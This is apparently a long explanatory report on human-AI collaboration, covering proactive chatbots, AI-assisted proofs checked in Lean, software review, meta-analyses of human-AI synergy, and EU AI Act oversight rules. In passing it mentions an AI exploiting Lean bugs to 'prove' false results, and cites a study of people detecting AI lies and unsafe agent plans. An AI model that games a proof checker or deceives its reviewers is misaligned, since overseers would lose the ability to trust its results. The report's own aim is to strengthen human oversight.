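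In *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI*, Saqr, Misiejuk and López-Pernas (2025) question whether people and chatbots collaborate at all. They studied 122 conversations in which 49 students asked a language model to generate data about a network, such as trade between 30 countries. Students gave an instruction in about 89 per cent of their prompts, disagreed with the model's output in 21 per cent and agreed with it in 5 per cent. After disagreeing, they most often specified what they wanted in more detail. The researchers call this pattern "instruct, serve, repeat" and say it arises partly because developers have optimised models to follow instructions.

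The assignments probably contributed to the pattern. They set requirements, such as the number of points in the network, and students got marks for meeting them, so it made sense to give specifications. All the students took the same course. The researchers coded only what the students wrote, so they could have missed an AI suggestion that changed a student's mind.

Co-creation can also include instructions. A receptionist who tells the AI to make a letter warmer is giving an order, but may have thought of it only after reading the AI's draft. The objection is strongest when the person knows exactly what they want from the start and spends ten messages getting the AI to produce it, because that is slow instruction even if the conversation is friendly.

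### Designing and training for initiative

Designers can change how much initiative an AI takes without changing the model, which partly answers the objection. Shao and colleagues added a step in which the agent first had to choose between working, sending a message and doing nothing. With GPT-4o and simulated users, this raised the balance of initiative in travel planning from 0.42 to 0.90, and in related work from 0.16 to 0.79. The quality of completed work rose too, though by less.

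Training can also make a model less passive. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots answer too soon because developers usually reward them for how good the next reply looks. A complete draft of a letter looks more helpful than a question about tone, even if the question would lead to a better letter. Their method simulates the next few turns after each possible reply, scores the simulated conversation, and trains the model to prefer replies that lead to higher scores. The score covers the quality of the result, how much the user has to read and write, and how engaging the conversation is.

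In a writing study with 201 people, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent compared with ordinary training. In simulations, simply instructing a model to ask more questions helped less, partly because it sometimes asked unnecessary ones.

Later projects have trained models more directly in when to speak. *SpeakRL* (2025) taught a model when to ask for clarification. The trained model completed more tasks than one that relied on prompting, and the average conversation fell from 8.12 turns to 5.82. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) used a variety of simulated users to teach agents to adapt to different preferences as well as finish the task.

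Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a small model to catch misunderstandings before the user sees them. The model can ask a question, write a draft or commit to a final answer. Before showing a draft, it predicts the user's reply, and if the predicted reply is a complaint, it revises the draft. During training, the model learns from how a simulated user would have replied to each draft, including the discarded ones. This raised accuracy on maths problems from 74.1 per cent, under a more standard form of the same training, to 79.6 per cent. Encouraging the model to ask more questions lowered its scores in maths, coding and writing. This fits Horvitz's rule that a question has to be worth the interruption.

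Zeng and colleagues relied on simulated users, which are a useful but imperfect substitute for people. In Collaborative Gym, the same kinds of failure tended to be common with simulated and real users, but the rates differed. Communication failed in 80 per cent of simulated sessions and 65 per cent of real ones.

Another problem is that simulated users usually have a fixed goal. In Wu and colleagues' simulated writing task, the user's target was an existing article, and the model scored well if the final text resembled it. This can teach a model to find out what someone already wants, but it gives the model little credit for helping them discover that they want something else, as the receptionist did when the explanation became an invitation to dinner. A newer evaluation, *AcCoRD* (2026), comes closer by testing agents with users whose preferences change.

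## Co-creation in research, software and writing

When a person and an AI make something together, the person's share can be large or very small. In some mathematics papers from late 2026, people checked and rewrote ideas that came almost entirely from AI. In others, they gave the AI a partial proof and built on its answer. In software projects, people and AI alternate between joint planning, delegation and review. At Procter & Gamble, staff who used AI wrote higher-rated proposals in less time, but other experiments suggest that AI can make different people's work more alike. Co-creation does not by itself provide oversight, because a contributor may be unable to check the AI's part.

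### Two algorithms with different shares of work

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect a network, such as the cheapest set of cables that joins every town in a county. Computer scientists had long wanted a method that finds one in linear time, with work that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. One known method did this by making random choices, but the best method without them was slower by a factor that stays below five for any network anyone could build. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor in November 2026.

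The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three researchers on how they produced a proof with AI. They reported that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra), with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers carefully verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had once spent about two years on the same problem.

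The work behind *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) involved more back-and-forth between the researcher and AI. A minimum cut is the set of connections with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. The researcher wanted to know how much information it takes to prove that a cut is minimum when each query reveals only the total weight of the connections across one possible split.

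Before using AI, the researcher had proved that roughly *n*^(3/2) questions are enough for a network of *n* points in which every point connects to every other. With 10,000 points, that is about a million questions, compared with some 50 million connections. GPT-6 Astra used this proof to produce one for networks in general. Like the original, the new proof treated two cases separately, but it also needed a short way to certify how much can flow between two points.

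Another part of the paper began when a colleague, Paweł Gawrychowski, mentioned that a piece of an older algorithm also worked in this setting without random choices. The researcher wondered whether this piece could lead to a complete algorithm and asked Astra to try. Astra quickly wrote up the known piece and recognised the main obstacle, which was finding a small set of trees such that a minimum cut crosses at least one of them no more than twice.

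The second case is co-creation because the AI built on a human proof and hunch, and the researcher then built on the AI's output. The first looks more like delegation followed by human-in-the-loop review, although the rewriting was a real contribution to the paper. Both accounts are short and come from the people involved, so they don't show how many dead ends the AI produced or who spotted them.

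### Grading who did what

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) proposes five levels, from 0 to 4, of AI involvement in mathematical and machine-learning research. At level 0, people do everything. At level 1, the AI is a consultant, and the user must supply the context again in each session. At level 3 ("collaborator"), the person describes a task, the AI carries it out, and the person reviews each output before assigning the next task. At level 4, the AI runs a series of experiments from a research plan while the person steers and audits. One project can use several levels at once.

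Despite its name, level 3 is closer to in-the-loop review than to co-creation, and level 4 is close to on-the-loop monitoring. The scale measures the working arrangement rather than the result, so two researchers could both work at level 3 even if one supplied the key idea and the other only the question.

Grading a joint proof means asking what it would lack without the people or without the AI. A simple scheme has three classes: proofs in which the AI produced the central argument, human-led proofs in which the AI supplied an essential step, and proofs in which the AI merely helped. The spanning-tree paper belongs in the first class. The minimum-cut paper probably belongs in the second, but its general bound could be in the first, since the AI found the argument that made it general.

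Grading autonomy and novelty separately also helps, because an AI can work alone on something minor. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes two projects with Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind. In one, the agent produced all the mathematical content of a paper without human intervention. In the other, it went through 700 open problems and solved four by itself with solutions that appeared to be new. Human experts still had to judge whether the answers were correct and whether anyone had published them before.

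### What a machine-checked proof leaves for people to do

Ordinary proofs skip steps that an expert reader can fill in, and a mistake in a skipped step can go unnoticed. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, every step has to follow from explicit rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if one fails. It applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the steps.

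Verifying a proof in Lean spares people the longest part of the checking. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days. Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had not held up. Aaronson also wants Lean's developers to fix its remaining bugs urgently, because an AI could exploit them to "prove" something false.

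People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose a team asks an AI to prove in Lean that its new method finds a minimum spanning tree in linear time. If the formal statement says only that the method finds the tree, the proof could pass even if the method is very slow. The team has to read the statement and its definitions, which may fill a page or two, but can leave the thousands of lines of proof below them to Lean's kernel. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists other things a checked proof does not establish, including whether the result is new, whether it matters and how much people contributed.

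A proof can have a certificate without anyone understanding it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, under which certain approximate answers are as hard to find as exact ones. The paper came with a Lean certificate, but according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), apparently no human had yet understood the proof. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI help, and asked Astra to gather the claims about one component from throughout the paper.

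Explaining such proofs is becoming a human contribution in its own right. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and another AI system, Aristotle, solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős with a proof in Lean. A mathematician named Sothanaphan then turned the proof into an argument people could read, according to *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026).

Helping to build a proof may make it easier to understand. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), a mathematician and several AI agents work on a shared "blueprint", a diagram of the proof's steps and how they depend on one another. The mathematician chooses the overall approach and can click on any step to inspect it, edit it or have the agents split it. The agents keep splitting difficult steps until each piece is simple enough to prove automatically. The system then turns the diagram into readable prose to accompany the Lean proof. If an AI could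 find the proof alone in an afternoon, working this way would be slower, but the mathematician would understand why the proof works.

### How a software project changes arrangement

Suppose the hotel's developer wants the email system to hold messages with attachments for two hours, so that the receptionist can stop a mistaken one. The developer and a coding agent start by writing a plan. The agent reads the existing code and points out that booking confirmations also have attachments and some guests book from the car park. The developer limits the hold to bills. The agent asks what should happen to a bill sent late at night, and the developer decides it should wait until morning. This is co-creation because each answer changes the plan.

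The developer then tells the agent to build it and moves to an on-the-loop role, doing other work and checking the log occasionally. When the agent finishes, the developer must approve its changes before they go live, which is in-the-loop review. The developer notices that the two-hour delay starts when the guest's request arrives, not when the bill is ready, so some bills would go out with no delay. The developer and the agent hadn't specified in the plan when the delay should start, so they go back to planning.

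Helping with the plan made the developer a better reviewer in one way, because they knew what the hold was for. But they may also miss whatever the plan left out. If the developer and the AI both overlooked the separate account that the restaurant sends bills from, the code could match the plan and still leave those bills unprotected.

Some teams have deliberately shifted their effort towards planning. Google Cloud describes one that stopped arguing about the style of disposable, agent-written code and concentrated on the design of the software. Faster coding had not changed the number of bugs per line, so more code meant more bugs. Reviewers in other time zones could approve a change provided it passed its tests, which avoided 12-hour waits. Each change also came with an AI-written guide to what it did, what it might break and how risky it was. The guide saves time, but an AI that missed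 a problem in the code may leave it out of the guide too.

Company figures give a rough idea of how much people still do. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 75 per cent of Google's new code in 2026, up from 25 per cent in October 2024, and human developers reviewed it. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both figures can be true because the first measures who wrote the code and the second measures whether anyone guided the work. The 88 per cent could include changes where a developer typed one sentence and changes where a developer argued over the design all morning, so it doesn't measure how much of the work was co-creation.

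Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar finding at Google DeepMind, which saw no significant overall speed-up in its AI research. By contrast, OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that many of its staff think such tools are meaningfully speeding up research. OpenAI delegates a lot of work this way, but people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model. The company also has an obvious interest in how well this arrangement appears to work.

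### Product ideas and advertisements

The best-known business experiment took place at Procter & Gamble, the maker of household goods. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals develop ideas for real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Human experts then rated the proposals.

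| Who wrote the proposal | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 standard deviations |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 standard deviations |

A gain of 0.37 would lift a proposal from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, and took about 16 per cent less time than one person without it. Pairs with AI did little better on average than individuals with AI, but they produced more of the very best proposals.

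AI also changed what people proposed. Researchers tended to suggest technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones when they worked without AI, but both groups wrote more balanced proposals with it. This is a benefit if the ideas are sound, but people were also proposing more ideas from outside their own expertise. The experts rated proposals on paper, so the experiment does not show which products would have worked.

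In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) paired 2,310 people with either another person or an AI agent in an online workspace where both partners could chat, edit text and change images. The pairs made 11,138 advertisements for a think tank. People working with AI sent more messages about the content and fewer social messages, and did 20 per cent less direct editing of the text. Their output per person was 60 per cent higher, but a human pair's output is divided by two, so someone with an AI can score higher on this measure while making fewer advertisements than the pair.

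The pairs with AI wrote better text, but the human pairs produced better images. Ju and Aral then ran the advertisements online, where people saw them about five million times. Better text and better images both helped the advertisements, and overall the two kinds of pair did about equally well. The AI agents were from 2025, and image models have improved since, so the weakness with images may be gone. The change in how people spent their time seems more likely to last.

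### Better stories that are more alike

A magazine that receives 300 stories cares whether they are similar, but a company that needs one good advertisement may not care whether it looks like its competitors' advertisements. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some had no help, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Around 600 other people judged the stories.

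Stories by writers who could get five ideas from an AI scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, which included how suitable a story was for publication. The least creative writers gained most. Each writer had a reason to use the AI, but the stories written with its ideas resembled one another more than those written without them.

This can happen even if every suggestion is good. If a model opens one sea story in four with a mysterious map, then about five of 20 writers who follow its suggestions will start with a map. An editor who reads all 20 stories will tire of the repeated opening, even though each story may seem fresh on its own.

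Padmakumar and He (2024) found a possible cause in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*. People wrote essays alone, with the original GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI trained on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays less varied. The loss came from the text the model contributed, while the parts people wrote stayed as varied as before. This suggests that training a model to be helpful can also narrow its suggestions. Goodarzi (2026), in *Peeling Back the Layers*, a review of research on co-creativity, likewise blames training that rewards coherence and predictability.

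Some experiments have not found the loss of variety that Goodarzi treats as a general danger of generative AI. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze et al., 2025), more than 800 people saw ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants, then gave their own. People who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied set, though their individual ideas were no more creative. Unlike Doshi and Hauser's writers, they read the AI's ideas as examples and did not ask for help with a particular piece.

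In *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) changed the story experiment by having the AI generate plots in the roles of ten characters with different backgrounds and tastes. Each character's plots were very similar to each other but not to those of other characters. Stories based on this mixed pool were as varied as those written without AI. Writing with AI therefore doesn't have to reduce variety, but avoiding the loss took a deliberate effort that an individual writer has little reason to make.

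Slower co-creation might help too. Goodarzi cites a study of CoQuest, a system for developing research questions, in which delays gave people time to think about several questions at once and led to better results. This is evidence about quality rather than variety, but people with time to think may be less likely to take the first idea they are offered.

### Who answers for the AI's part

Suppose the hotel's receptionist and an AI write a fire-safety guide for staff together. The receptionist, who knows the building, corrects the escape routes and rewrites the instructions for guests who use wheelchairs. The AI adds a section on which extinguisher to use on which fire, and the receptionist improves its wording. Both contribute and respond to each other throughout. But the receptionist doesn't know whether the extinguisher advice is right, and nobody else has looked at it.

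A fire officer could read that section before the hotel prints the guide, which would add a human in the loop where one is needed. The commercial staff at Procter & Gamble would need similar help with technical claims they could not judge. Mathematicians can use Lean to do some of this checking, but fire safety and marketing have no equivalent proof checker.

Researchers have started to say more precisely what AI did in their work. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* reports using GPT-6 Astra for the proofs and Claude Opus 5.5 for most of the Lean version, with Astra reviewing the code and documentation after each session. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) acknowledges that two OpenAI models helped to develop some proofs and draft the text, and its author released Lean files for readers to check. Disclosure is separate from responsibility, since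 a researcher can be open about an AI's contribution without being able to defend it, or check every line without mentioning the AI.

Co-creation turns into human review of AI work when the person stops shaping the product and only decides whether to accept it. At level 4 of the writing scale in *We need to be able to talk about AI use*, the person supplies the outline, then revises and approves text whose sentences all come from the AI. The essay describes this as a move from creator to curator. At level 5, a short prompt produces the whole work. The boundaries between levels are blurred, and a project can slide from one to the next without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a co-author who argues over every paragraph at the start of a report may get tired and accept the last ten pages unread.

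Those ten pages are AI work with a human name on it, because the co-author neither shaped nor checked them. The spanning-tree paper is different, even though AI supplied nearly all its ideas, because the researchers verified the proof, made it easier to follow and said openly where the ideas came from. Which parts a person changed or verified, and whether they could explain and defend the rest, is therefore a better test than how many words they wrote.

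Answering those questions later requires a record of the work, such as the drafts and prompts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls for complete provenance records in systems that automate research. For the fire-safety guide, a note of who checked each section would have been enough, and it would have shown that nobody had checked the advice on extinguishers.

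## Whether people with AI outperform the better of the two

On average, people do better with AI than alone, but a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two working alone. Two large reviews of experiments, from 2024 and 2026, both found this. The results vary widely, and some pairs do better than either partner alone. The averages are also poor evidence about safety, because a reviewer or monitor can stop a rare disaster without noticeably changing average performance.

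### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose a hotel tests its receptionists on old refund requests for which it knows the right answer. They get 70 per cent right alone, the AI gets 82 per cent right alone, and receptionists who use the AI get 78 per cent right. Augmentation is how much better people do with the AI than without it, which here is 8 percentage points. Synergy is how much better people do with the AI than whichever of the two does better alone. Here that is the AI, so synergy is minus 4 points, and the hotel would make fewer mistakes if it let the AI decide.

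Experiments score performance in different units, such as minutes, marks or percentages. To combine them, researchers convert each result to an effect size called Hedges' *g*:

*g = (average with AI − average of the comparison) / standard deviation × small-sample correction*

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If it is 16 points at the hotel, augmentation is 8/16, or 0.5, and synergy is −4/16, or −0.25. With 20 people in each group, the correction shrinks both figures by about 2 per cent. If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation of 0.5 means the average receptionist with AI outscores about 69 per cent of receptionists without it.

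Which comparison matters depends on whether the organisation could use the AI alone. If the law requires a doctor to make a diagnosis, the hospital can't, so it mainly needs to know whether doctors do better with the AI than without it (augmentation). An organisation that could hand the whole job to the AI needs to know whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two (synergy).

### Experiments up to 2023

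*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation of 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (synergy of −0.23, with an uncertainty range of −0.39 to −0.07).

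The result depended heavily on who was better alone. When the person was stronger, synergy averaged 0.46, and when the AI was stronger, it averaged −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that kept the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
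| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Both pairs could have done better than either partner alone. If the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on about 88 per cent of the reviews and 95 per cent of the birds. But when their answers differ, someone has to choose between them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, since someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for telling when the AI is wrong.

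Synergy also varied by type of task, averaging −0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended. The difference was statistically significant. However, the creation figure came from only 34 effect sizes, and its range of −0.09 to 0.48 included zero. The review therefore showed that synergy was higher in creation tasks than in decision tasks, but not that it was above zero in creation tasks.

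### Experiments with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone built a self-updating review of generative AI. AI agents search for papers, select those that qualify and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, they had screened 15,495 records and kept 420 papers.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
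|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

The loss of synergy looks larger in the new data, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks it to −0.20. The two reviews show that generative AI has not removed the problem, at least in the experiments published so far, but not that joint work has got worse. A separate review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also found that clinicians using language models did not always beat the models alone.

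Vaccaro and colleagues report that the 2024 advantage of creation tasks for synergy does not reappear in the 2026 data. They also report that the AI clearly outperformed people in decision tasks, whereas the two performed more alike in creation tasks. A pair has less to beat when the AI is no better than the person, so creation tasks may have done well in 2024 because the AI was weaker at them, and not because creating things suits joint work. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, another review, found an effect of 0.54 across 44 studies of creative tasks. It compared people with AI only to people without it, so that figure measures augmentation.

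Augmentation and synergy were both greater in experiments that used division of labour, where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task instead of both answering the same question. At the hotel, the AI might calculate what a guest paid while the receptionist judges whether the complaint is fair. Dividing the work could help because nobody has to decide whose answer to use.

The evidence that division of labour affects synergy is weaker than the evidence that it affects augmentation. If division of labour made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the data would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time for synergy and 0.5 per cent for augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues tested at least seven characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. A strict correction for seven tests would require a figure below about 0.7 per cent, which only the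 augmentation result meets. Experiments that divide the labour may also differ from the rest in other ways.

### How far to trust the averages

The average of −0.35 predicts little about any particular job, because more than 90 per cent of the variation between results came from something other than sampling error, such as differences in the people, the tasks and the AI systems.

The synergy figure also comes from only the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone, compared with 451 that measured augmentation. Researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well. The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished.

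The AI agents that did the review could also have made mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers. It found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers it checked for extraction errors. That is reassuring, but with a sample of 30, up to about one paper in ten could still contain errors.

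Most of the experiments in the 2024 review were short. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) found that participants typically judged 30 cases in one session, without practice. A half-hour experiment can't show whether a receptionist who has worked with the same system for a year uses it better or has stopped checking it.

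Peer review takes time, so the averages also lag behind the newest models. Synergy is harder to achieve with better models, unless people also improve or still have knowledge the AI lacks. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who talked to a language model beat both the model and people working alone. They suggest that, on factual questions, people may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy is sensible, but it helps less as models answer more questions correctly.

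### Whether people can learn to use the AI better

Berger and colleagues reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review to see whether participants had any chance to learn. Researchers told participants the right answer after their decisions in only 10 of the papers. The reanalysis first appeared in December 2025, and *PNAS* has since published it.

| What participants received | Average synergy | Uncertainty range |
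|---|---|---|
| The AI's explanations and feedback on the right answer | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| The AI's explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. Suppose the hotel's AI recommends a refund "because the guest complained within 24 hours". A receptionist who learns the outcome of each case might notice after a few weeks that the AI is often wrong when it gives that reason, while one who never learns the outcomes can only judge whether the reason sounds reasonable.

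The finding is promising but rests on thin evidence. The average for explanations with feedback comes from 24 effect sizes, and its range includes zero. No experiment compared participants who got feedback with participants who didn't, so the experiments with feedback may have had better results for another reason. More than a third of the effect sizes with feedback came from one 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues, in which people classified reviews and answered questions from a law-school entrance test. The reanalysis also didn't cover modern chatbots. idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) notes that conversation could make personal feedback easier to give, but whether the finding applies to chatbots remains open.

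Feedback might also show people when the AI is adding nothing new. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* describes an MIT study that found advice can make a team worse if the person doesn't realise the AI is repeating what they already know. For example, a receptionist who has read an angry email may feel surer about giving a refund when the AI agrees, even though the AI has only read the same email.

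Conversation itself may help people use AI well. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People got 55.5 per cent right alone, while GPT-4o got 71 per cent right. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, so the pair beat both. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

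The people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. Those whose prompts took account of what the AI knew and didn't know tended to gain more from it, though they were not clearly better alone. The questions were multiple-choice and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the size of the gain may not last. Still, the experiment shows that a pair can achieve synergy even when the AI is the stronger of the two.

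### What the averages mean for each arrangement

The averages are most relevant to human-in-the-loop work. In more than 95 per cent of the 2024 comparisons, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. The losses where the AI was stronger fit the error formula for review, under which reviewers must become more discerning as the AI improves. But most participants lacked the training and years of practice that the Swedish radiologists had.

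These experiments provide almost no evidence about human-on-the-loop work. Berger and colleagues found that only 2 of the 370 effect sizes came from setups where the system acted unless a person vetoed it. Every experiment gave participants one task at a time in a laboratory or online, whereas someone monitoring a system may be busy with other work, such as checking in a coach party, when an alert arrives.

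A "creation task" need not involve co-creation, since the term also covers a poem that someone requests and accepts in its first draft. Even a reliable advantage for creation tasks would therefore not show that people and AI get better results by responding to each other's changes, and neither would an advantage for division of labour. Well-known experiments on joint writing often do not test the AI working alone. The Procter & Gamble experiment did not, so it measured augmentation, or whether people with AI outperform people without it.

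### Rare, severe errors

A reviewer can lower average accuracy and still be well worth having. Suppose the hotel's AI decides 10,000 refunds. It makes 300 small mistakes that cost 20 euros each and two payments of 50,000 euros each to fraudsters. A receptionist who reviews every decision stops both frauds but misses all the small mistakes and wrongly overturns 100 correct decisions, each of which costs 20 euros.

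| | AI alone | AI with receptionist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 302 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Cost of mistakes | €106,000 | €8,000 |

Synergy is negative when measured by accuracy, even though the receptionist has prevented more than 90 per cent of the financial damage. A typical experiment would not detect this benefit because, with one fraud in every 5,000 cases and 30 cases per participant, only about one participant in 170 would see a fraud.

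Vaccaro and colleagues similarly wrote in 2024 that people may be worth including in radiology or bail decisions if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even where the AI is more accurate on average. They suggested measures that account for how serious each kind of error is. The choice of measure can change the result, as in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), where experts used AI to mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. The experts typically did not beat the AI at marking individual awakenings, but they often beat it on the total counts that matter for diagnosis.

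People may still miss the severe errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help can make people worse at catching them even when their average performance stays the same or improves. The researchers collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions, such as whether an AI was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. For each question, they took the most common answer among three people. Some people worked alone, some chose from up to three answers suggested by an AI, and some worked through subtasks for which the AI had filled in the answers it was confident about.

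| Accuracy on | People alone | With suggested answers | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

People with AI help did better on the questions the AI got right, which hid most of their loss on the questions it got wrong. Offering alternative answers did not solve the problem. In the lie-detection task, when the AI's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time. The subtasks were meant to divide the work, but in one set of questions the AI had already filled in 96 per cent of them, so people mostly reviewed what it had done. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of the groups does not establish that the AI's help caused the differences.

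Riedl and Weidmann found the same pattern in data from Bansal and colleagues. On average, people with AI advice beat both people alone and the AI alone, but they did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. An experiment can therefore show positive synergy even when the people in it have become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

This loss can be avoided. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases in which one side had not responded. With AI help, they generally did better than either the AI or people working alone. They also caught most of the AI's mistakes, which the study could show because it counted those mistakes separately, as the coding-agent experiment did with dangerous commands.

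## Which arrangement fits which work

The law sometimes determines how much a person must do. From December 2027 the EU will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, though it mostly leaves open whether someone approves each output or monitors the system as it runs. An organisation that is free to choose should first ask whether anyone can undo an error and how quickly the error would cause harm. These and other considerations often favour different arrangements, so many workflows need more than one. People disagree about whether some decisions need human involvement even if the AI would make fewer mistakes alone.

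### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

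- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

A reviewer most needs the power to override the system's output, while a monitor most needs the power to stop the system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally allows either arrangement, provided that oversight matches the system's risks, autonomy and context. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not bind police or border authorities where the law considers it disproportionate.

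The article gives overseers five abilities but sets no standard for how well they use them. A person could have all five and still catch only one dangerous command in seven, as the testers of the coding agent did. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak protection, since the bias affects even people who have been told to check. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen but can't stop an employer from demanding four hundred approvals an hour.

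Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

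### The gap that a nominal reviewer opens

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, which include the right to obtain human intervention, give one's view and contest the decision.

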